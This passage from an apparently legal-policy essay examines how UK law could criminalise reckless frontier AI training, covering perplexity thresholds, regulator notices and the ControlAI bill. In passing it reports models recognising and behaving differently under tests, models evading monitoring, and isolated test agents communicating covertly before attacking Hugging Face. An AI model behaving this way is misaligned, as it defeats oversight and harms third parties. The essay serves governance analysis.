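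Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that newer models are better at spotting artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. Perhaps surprisingly, in one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

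Such a test is useful for comparing two models but much less useful as a pass mark, because nobody can be sure how a score relates to behaviour outside the laboratory, or even whether the score is too harsh or too lenient.

### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This might avoid some of the difficulties described above.

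The calculation uses text that the model has not seen in training. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, the larger the penalty. The model's "loss", or log-perplexity, is the average penalty, so lower is better. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

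That was the score of GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's models developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once losses fell below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. He expected further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but did not know what they would be.

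He therefore wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One advantage of perplexity is that developers don't have to guess in advance which dangerous ability to test for. They have tracked perplexity since GPT-2, whereas the MMLU benchmark stopped being informative within a few years.

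Pachocki acknowledged four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so as models approach it, a tiny improvement in score may bring a large gain in ability.

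The choice of test data would matter a great deal in court. OpenAI measured these scores on its own internal code. Rivals cannot find out how their models would score on that code, so a criminal limit would have to use different texts. If the regulator published the texts, companies could train on them and get misleadingly low scores, though this would not help them evade the limit. If the regulator kept the texts secret, companies could object that they lacked fair notice, as they could with any secret test.

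Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that models divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the perplexity score, and that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was a measurement artefact. On that graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. Reuters reported that the plan did not specify what the milestone was, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

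On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders said in *People must remain in control of the future* that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can monitor a model. They also acknowledged that interpreting any shared standard would take some judgement.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important was that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks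 into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

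Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). He argued that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that its loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. For example, it might leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later.

Kaplan's last objection was that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan also said that Anthropic's larger recent models scored better than its smaller ones on automated tests of misaligned behaviour, but he warned that larger models may also be better at noticing when they are being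 tested.

He proposed tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. He would also place outside auditors inside companies and require a delay before a new model is used to help build the next one. This combination would probably give a more accurate picture of danger than perplexity alone, but it would be much harder to turn into an offence, because somebody has to decide how to weigh a worrying result on one measure against a reassuring result on another.

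### Punishing people who game the measure

Legal rules use something measurable in place of what lawmakers care about, and the two may not match. The Institute for Law & AI calls this the "governance misspecification problem", borrowing from research on AI systems that pursue a goal their designers specified badly.

Criminal law often relies on imperfect measures of danger. A driver in England with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood is guilty of an offence even if he drives well. But the limit is public, the police use approved devices, and Parliament closed an obvious loophole by requiring a driver who claims that he drank only after he stopped driving to prove it.

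The Volkswagen diesel scandal is a closer parallel to AI. Its engineers wrote software that detected when a car was being tested for emissions and reduced its pollution until the test was over. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to charges that included conspiracy and obstruction of justice. Prosecutors had evidence that people had set out to deceive the regulator, so they did not have to show that the official test perfectly measured pollution on the road.

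A similar approach could work for a perplexity limit or a capability test. The law would punish anyone who knowingly manipulated a score or hid a result, but it would not treat a bad score as proof of dangerousness. However, somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software, whereas an AI model may behave differently under test without being told to. If it does, there would be deceit to punish only if the developer knew that the model was recognising the test and sent the regulator the flattering result anyway.

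Legitimate choices can also worsen a score. A company might leave computer code out of pretraining to save money, so the prosecutor would need emails or witnesses to show that the real reason was to avoid the limit. The offence would therefore catch careless cheats more easily than careful ones, as fraud offences generally do.

### Recklessness when experts disagree

A general offence of reckless training or release seems to avoid the need for exact measures. In English law, a person is usually reckless if they take a risk they know about and doing so is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them. The prosecutor does not have to prove that harm was likely.

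Proving that an AI executive knew of some risk might be easy, but a prosecutor would want more specific evidence, such as a failed test or a memo from the safety team. According to Lebanon24's *مقياس جديد قد يضع حدوداً لسباق الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Anthropic's share prospectus warned that the technology might carry catastrophic or existential risks. Such a general warning to investors proves little about what an executive believed about a particular model on a particular day. If it were enough, every executive in the industry would count as aware of the risk in every release, and companies would have a good reason to stop publishing warnings.

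It is harder to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, but expert disagreement about its size is not always a defence. Suppose a model might help someone carry out an attack that would kill a million people. One expert puts the chance of this at one in ten, and another at one in 10,000. Even on the lower estimate, the expected death toll from the release would be 100, so a jury could find the risk unreasonable without deciding which expert was right.

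Recklessness depends on what the defendant actually believed, so an executive who sincerely agrees with a serious expert that the risk is practically zero is not reckless, however foolish that optimism is. A company could also make sure that it consulted only optimistic experts.

Under a negligence standard, a court would ask what a competent developer would have done. But competent developers disagree about that, and most of them work for the handful of companies that might be on trial. English courts do not usually find a doctor negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports. In those cases, courts can draw on many thousands of doctors outside the defendant's hospital and a long record of which treatments work. If three AI companies skipped the same safety test, each could cite the other two as evidence that skipping it was normal.

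A narrower fault element would be easier to prove. The court could ask whether an executive approved a release knowing or suspecting that a required test was unfinished, rather than whether she knowingly took an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Experts who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can still agree on whether the company ran the test. A conviction would imply less serious wrongdoing, so the maximum sentence should probably be lower.

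### Rules and standards

Lawmakers have long had to choose between precise rules, such as "complete these tests", and broad standards, such as "do not take unreasonable risks". In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and colleagues asked how specific requirements should be, and who should specify them, for each of nine frontier AI safety practices, including securing model weights, reporting vulnerabilities and testing for dangerous capabilities.

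"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" argues that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles are less certain and cost more to enforce, but they adapt better, especially where a regulator doesn't yet know which behaviour is safest. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as regulators learn more. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and that safety practices are still immature.

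This advice suits a regulator that can talk to a company, disagree with it and ask for changes. It suits prosecution less well, because principles are most useful when a defendant can least easily tell what they require.

British law punishes employers who breach the broad "reasonably practicable" standard. But by 1974 inspectors, insurers and courts knew enough about guarding machines to explain to a jury what a sensible employer would have done. Nobody yet knows as much about supervising a thousand AI agents.

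Some of the nine practices are more mature than others, however. Security for model weights draws on decades of experience with protecting other secrets, so lawmakers could write fairly exact rules for it now. They could do the same for incident reporting, since the main questions are whether a company knew of an incident and whether it told the regulator within, say, 72 hours. Rules about which capability results should stop a release would be much more speculative, and results from 2026 would probably have made any rules written in 2025 out of date.

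Some offences could therefore be defined precisely from the start, such as crossing a notification threshold without notifying, giving false test results, releasing a model before completing a required test, or ignoring an order to stop. Each depends on an event that leaves a record, and a defendant could understand the offence without settling how dangerous the model was. An offence of releasing an "unsafe" model, without defining the term further, is not yet precise enough, because a jury would have to choose between expert witnesses on a question that the leading developers were still arguing about in December 2026.

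## How could the work be divided between an Act, regulations and a regulator?

Parliament could write an offence of reckless frontier training in at least three ways. It could set out the whole offence in an Act, it could create the offence in an Act and leave the definitions to regulations, or it could let a regulator order a named developer to stop, and make it a crime to disobey. The choice affects who can go to prison for the same conduct and how much warning they get.

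### Three clauses for the same danger

These clauses are invented, and real ones would be much longer. An Act-only version might read:

> A person commits an offence if they train a frontier model that has a dangerous capability, and are reckless as to whether the training puts the public at serious risk. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A dangerous capability is the ability to break into a defended computer network, or to plan a biological attack, without expert help.

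A regulations version would keep the first sentence and replace the definitions:

> "Frontier model" and "dangerous capability" have the meanings given in regulations. Regulations may specify a capability as dangerous only if it could kill or seriously injure many people or disable essential services. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft.

A notice version would drop recklessness altogether:

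> The regulator may by notice order a developer to stop or change a training run if it reasonably believes that the run puts the public at serious risk. A developer that disobeys the notice without reasonable excuse commits an offence.

Under the Act-only and regulations versions, a jury decides whether the developer took an unreasonable risk. Under the notice version, the regulator has already judged the risk, so the jury decides only whether the developer received the notice, whether it obeyed and, if it didn't, whether it had a reasonable excuse.

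### One training run under each version

On 1 January a developer in England starts a training run on internet-connected computers. It plans to use 6 × 10^25 operations over 150 days, which is 4 × 10^23 a day, and to finish on 30 May. The planned total is well below the threshold of 10^26.

On 1 March the government lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^25, if the law allows this. The run has used about 2.4 × 10^25 operations by then and passes the new threshold on 16 March. On 20 April a test shows that the partly trained model can break into defended networks by itself. The executive in charge reads the result and lets the run continue, with the internet connection still on.

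Under the Act-only version, nobody commits an offence, because the run never reaches 10^26 and a minister cannot change a figure in an Act without a power to do so. Parliament can pass an Act in days, as it did with the Coronavirus Act, but it would need a new Act each time the threshold had to change. It could avoid these updates by writing "highly capable model" instead of a number. The executive would then probably be guilty from 20 April, but she could not be sure that her model counted until a jury decided that it did.

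Under the regulations version, the model counts as a frontier model from 16 March. That alone is not an offence, because nobody yet knows of a danger. If the jury finds the risk unreasonable, the executive commits the offence when she reads the result on 20 April and carries on, and the company is also guilty because she is a senior manager. A draft affirmative instrument normally takes six to eight weeks to pass through Parliament, so the minister would have published this one between about 4 and 18 January. The developer therefore had months of warning before April, but none before it started the run.

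Under the notice version, nothing that happens before the notice arrives is an offence. Suppose the regulator hears of the test on 24 April and serves a notice on 27 April, ordering the developer to stop by noon on 28 April. The crime begins only at that deadline. The developer gets very clear warning, but the executive's decision to carry on for the previous eight days goes unpunished. If the developer never tells the regulator about the test, the regulator may never serve a notice, and there would then be no crime. The notice version therefore needs a separate duty to report dangerous results quickly, with its own penalty.

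| Version | Effect of the March change | First day of the offence | Warning the developer had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only, with a number | None, without a new Act | Never | The Act |
| Act only, "highly capable model" | None | Probably 20 April | The Act, though its meaning was uncertain |
| Definitions in regulations | The model counts from 16 March | 20 April | A draft in January, after the run had begun |
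| Regulator's notice | None, unless the power covers only frontier models | 28 April | A notice addressed to it |

### What a regulator could do better

The notice version gives a regulator the most power, and the best argument for this is that nobody can list every warning sign in advance. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them then carried out the attack. A minister drafting regulations in June would probably not have thought to prohibit this, but an inspector who saw the messages could have ordered the company to disconnect the agents.

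A regulator can also see information that a developer would never put in a reply to a public consultation, such as its security arrangements or the details of a biological weapons test. It can choose a remedy that suits the case. In the April example, it might let the training continue once the developer had cut the internet connection, whereas a criminal court could only punish the developer afterwards.

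Speed matters too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wrote in June that policy, and especially legislation, "moves very slowly". For decades, inspectors have used prohibition notices under the 1974 Act to stop dangerous work immediately. But a regulator can act this quickly only if it knows what is happening. The Hugging Face agents exchanged messages for days before anyone noticed, even inside the company.

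### The bodies that exist

The UK has a body with the expertise and another with legal powers, but none with both. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ.

The institute cannot order a company to do anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to a model before release, or any action when its safety assessment differs from the company's. Its access also depends on the US government. The Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from some frontier models, and the institute had resumed testing by October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A statutory right of access would help with an unwilling company,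 but might not help much if the company's own government forbade it to comply.

Ofcom, by contrast, can demand information and impose large fines, but it regulates online services, not the training of AI models. Even some chatbots are outside its powers, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains. Ministers could use their new power over AI services to bring those chatbots under Ofcom, but Ofcom would still need to hire people who understand how a training run can go wrong, and it would be competing for them with the institute and the developers.

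MPs on the committee want a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, published in December 2025 by LabourList, a news site for Labour supporters, had argued for a simpler approach that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with the institute as the regulator.

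Keeping the institute separate from the regulator has an advantage, because companies will probably be more open with scientists who can't prosecute them. The advantage shrinks if the scientists must pass on everything they find. Parliament would have to decide which findings go to the regulator, and developers ought to know which ones before they hand over a model.

The government hasn't accepted the idea of a single regulator. In debates on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Lord Tarassenko proposed statutory powers for the institute and Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government was resisting, according to Mondaq. The government's own clause lets it gather information after a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.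 Miller, in *Cyber security*, objects that under this clause companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

### Proposals to block dangerous models

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposed an agency with "rulemaking and licensing powers", criminal as well as civil liability, and emergency powers to respond to fast-moving threats, as DailyAI summarises it. The US State Department commissioned the plan from Gladstone AI, a small AI safety company, which consulted more than 200 people from October 2022, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. The plan includes a note that its views are not the department's, and Congress did not adopt it.

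Amodei's proposals have moved closer to it during 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to "block or deter" the release of any model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. According to a summary in a hostile article, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could also block training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to a defined administrative process. That power would cover the April example, where the danger appears long before release.

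None of Amodei's five elements is a criminal offence. He wants companies to remain liable in the civil courts when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. But a power to block training needs some penalty for a company that ignores an order to stop. If the penalty is only a fine, a company might decide that finishing the model is worth more than the fine.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, objected to an earlier version of these ideas in August 2026, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait for tests while China won the race. This is a good objection to requiring approval for every model, but it is weaker against the notice version, under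 which a developer needs no permission and the regulator steps in only when it sees a particular danger.

His second objection was that OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace themselves and could slow down without asking anyone. He made it in a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He suspected them both of wanting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A company can restrain itself without a law, but that doesn't bind its rivals, and Amodei had argued that regulation was needed for firms unwilling to cooperate.

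Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, raises a more practical objection in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. He says nobody can enforce a ban on models above a capability threshold until reliable measures of capability exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, under which the evaluator could not block deployment. It says the threshold definitions and the institutions to assess models had yet to be built, and that policymakers would have to do most of that work. A notice based on a specific danger needs less precise measurement than a general threshold, though a tribunal would still want evidence.

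### How a regulator can come to depend on the industry

Sacks's suspicion about capture deserves to be taken seriously whatever his motives. Most people who understand frontier training have worked for a developer, may want to work for one later, or rely on developers for access. Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Funding can add to this pressure. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, US$1 billion over five years.

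A panel appointed by California's governor recommended in November that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that companies no longer choose who inspects them. Both ideas would work in Britain, but they wouldn't deal with the shortage of independent experts. That would probably require higher public-sector salaries and a period during which inspectors can't join a company they have inspected, though this restriction would also put off some good candidates.

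Rules can favour large developers even when the regulator is honest. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has warned of "regulatory moats". A requirement to employ a team of testers costs OpenAI a tiny share of its revenue but could put a start-up out of business. Imposing the requirement by notice to a named developer avoids this, because companies that have not received a notice need not comply.

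Ministers can put pressure on a regulator too. In 2025 they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time. Jennings-Trace reports in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* that the government insisted the institute's work wouldn't change. The institute also lists its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as the prime minister's AI adviser. That may be useful for policy, but it would be awkward if the same person had to decide whether to stop a training run that the prime minister had welcomed.

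The United States has restricted access to AI models without a proper procedure for stop orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). If a regulator had to publish its reasons for issuing and withdrawing a notice, with the sensitive parts removed, outsiders would have a better chance of telling whether the companies had fixed the problem or lobbied well.

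A regulator could also be too cautious, because the public will blame it for a disaster it failed to stop, but hardly anyone will be aware that one of its notices delayed a useful medicine by a year. Excessive caution in Britain might not even reduce the risk, since a developer could train the same model abroad.

Finally, a regulator that lacks the staff to write its own requirements may tell each developer to follow its own safety plan. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic has shown that a company can write one plan to satisfy the law and keep another for real use. If the April notice ordered the developer to follow its safety plan "as amended from time to time", the developer could change what counts as an offence at any time by amending the plan. The notice should instead list the steps it requires, even if the regulator copies some of them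 from the plan.

### A British bill that uses all three methods

The most detailed British proposal is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, the parliamentary lawyer who had warned MPs about irrational Covid offences, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like this one rarely become law. The government won't back it but is exploring narrower measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

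ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would set the offence, the maximum sentence and the definition of superintelligence in the Act itself. Developing superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

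The Home Secretary would have to make regulations prescribing precautions to stop AI systems from improving at "precursor skills", which include hacking and manipulating people. Breaking these regulations would be an offence in itself. If the breach was connected with the risk, it would also be enough to prove reckless disregard, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The court would presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved a precursor skill.

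In the April example, the test result shows a large improvement in hacking. If the developer had also skipped a prescribed precaution, such as filtering its training data, the prosecutor would have most of a case for an offence with a maximum sentence of life. The regulations behind that case would follow the negative procedure, so Parliament would vote on them only if someone objected. The Home Secretary could also add to a list of research goals whose intentional pursuit carries the same maximum sentence. This is a very strong power for a minister, even though both Houses would have to approve additions and each goal would have to make superintelligence significantly more likely.

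The bill would also let the Home Secretary issue notices suspending an activity after a suspected or likely breach, or giving an emergency direction to a company that had broken no rule. Disobeying either could mean two years in prison. ControlAI's separate *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which covers last-resort powers, suggests that it could be the first law to define superintelligence.

The bill would require the Home Secretary, before making regulations on precautions, to tell Parliament which threats they address, how each precaution is supposed to work, and why they go no further than necessary. That would give MPs much better information than they normally get with a statutory instrument.

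### Limits on the offence itself

The simplest safeguard is for the Act to set a maximum penalty. ControlAI's bill does this for most of its offences but lets the Home Secretary choose the maximum fine for failing to take precautions. There is no obvious reason for this exception. For companies, the maximum should probably be a share of worldwide revenue, because a fixed sum that would ruin a start-up would mean little to OpenAI. But a maximum penalty does not stop a minister from widening the conduct that the offence covers.

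A fault element protects people better if the prosecutor must actually prove it. Under the invented regulations, an executive who never saw the April test result would be acquitted. Under ControlAI's bill she might be convicted, because "reckless disregard" includes failing to give due consideration to a risk that a reasonable person with the same expertise would have acted on. That standard is closer to negligence than to recklessness in its usual sense. A maximum sentence of life imprisonment for negligence would be extraordinary, particularly when experts disagree about what a reasonable developer would do.

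A fault requirement gives defendants less protection when the offence is breaching a regulator's notice, because anyone who reads the notice knows what it requires. Protection has to come from the quality of the regulator's decision and the right to challenge it.

### Limits on changing the rules

A duty to consult gives developers early warning as well as a chance to object. Consultation would take twelve weeks and Parliament another six to eight, so the process would last at least 18 weeks. To change the threshold on 1 March, the government would therefore have had to publish its plan in October, more than two months before the run began. The developer could then have designed a smaller run or waited. The government should also have to consult independent scientists and the public. The duty would need an exception for emergencies, which the government would be tempted to use often.

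An emergency order should lapse quickly unless Parliament approves it. Suppose the minister lowers the threshold on 1 March without a vote, and the order expires after 28 days unless MPs approve it. If they don't, the old threshold would return before the April test, and the executive would commit no offence by carrying on. A deadline like this makes the government find time for a debate, although the pandemic showed that it doesn't guarantee a good one.

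The emergency directions ControlAI proposes would last up to six months. The Home Secretary could renew them any number of times without a parliamentary vote, after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament a statement of reasons. It seems sensible to require a judge's approval for extending an order against one developer, and a vote for emergency rules that apply to everyone. Six months is long enough for a developer to lose its place at the frontier, and a judge could review its case better than MPs, who shouldn't judge a single company using evidence they may not be allowed to see.

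Ordinary regulations could carry expiry dates too. If a threshold expired after two years, the government would have to justify it again using newer evidence. ControlAI's bill requires a review of the precautions at least every six months, but a minister can review a rule and leave it unchanged. A busy government might forget to renew an expiring threshold, and the offence would then disappear by accident. Parliament could prevent that by putting a fallback threshold in the Act.

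Transitional protection is the safeguard that matters most to a developer in the middle of a run, but it can easily be too generous. If the March regulations exempted existing runs for 90 days, this run would be exempt until it finished at the end of May, and the executive could ignore the April result without committing the offence. A better exemption would cover only requirements the developer could not reasonably have met in time, such as applying for a licence or commissioning an outside audit. It would not excuse anyone who carried on after learning of a danger.

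### Appeals

ControlAI's bill has no right of appeal against suspension notices or emergency directions, so a developer would have to seek judicial review, which mostly tests whether a decision was lawful. A specialist tribunal with expert members could consider whether the model was dangerous, and could hear sensitive evidence in private.

A right of appeal would also help the regulator. In *Wicks*, the House of Lords stopped a defendant from challenging a notice at his trial partly because he could have appealed against it earlier. If an AI law offered no appeal, a court might be more willing to let a developer argue at trial that the notice was invalid, which could turn the case into a long dispute about the regulator's original decision.

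The hardest choice is whether an appeal should suspend the notice. If it did, the developer in the example could appeal on 28 April and finish the model by 30 May, perhaps before the tribunal had heard the case. If it didn't, a mistaken notice could leave thousands of expensive chips idle. But a developer can save a partly trained model and resume later, so a short stop would cost money but not destroy the work. That favours keeping the notice in force and giving the tribunal a tight deadline, perhaps seven days, to decide whether the run may continue while it considers the full appeal.
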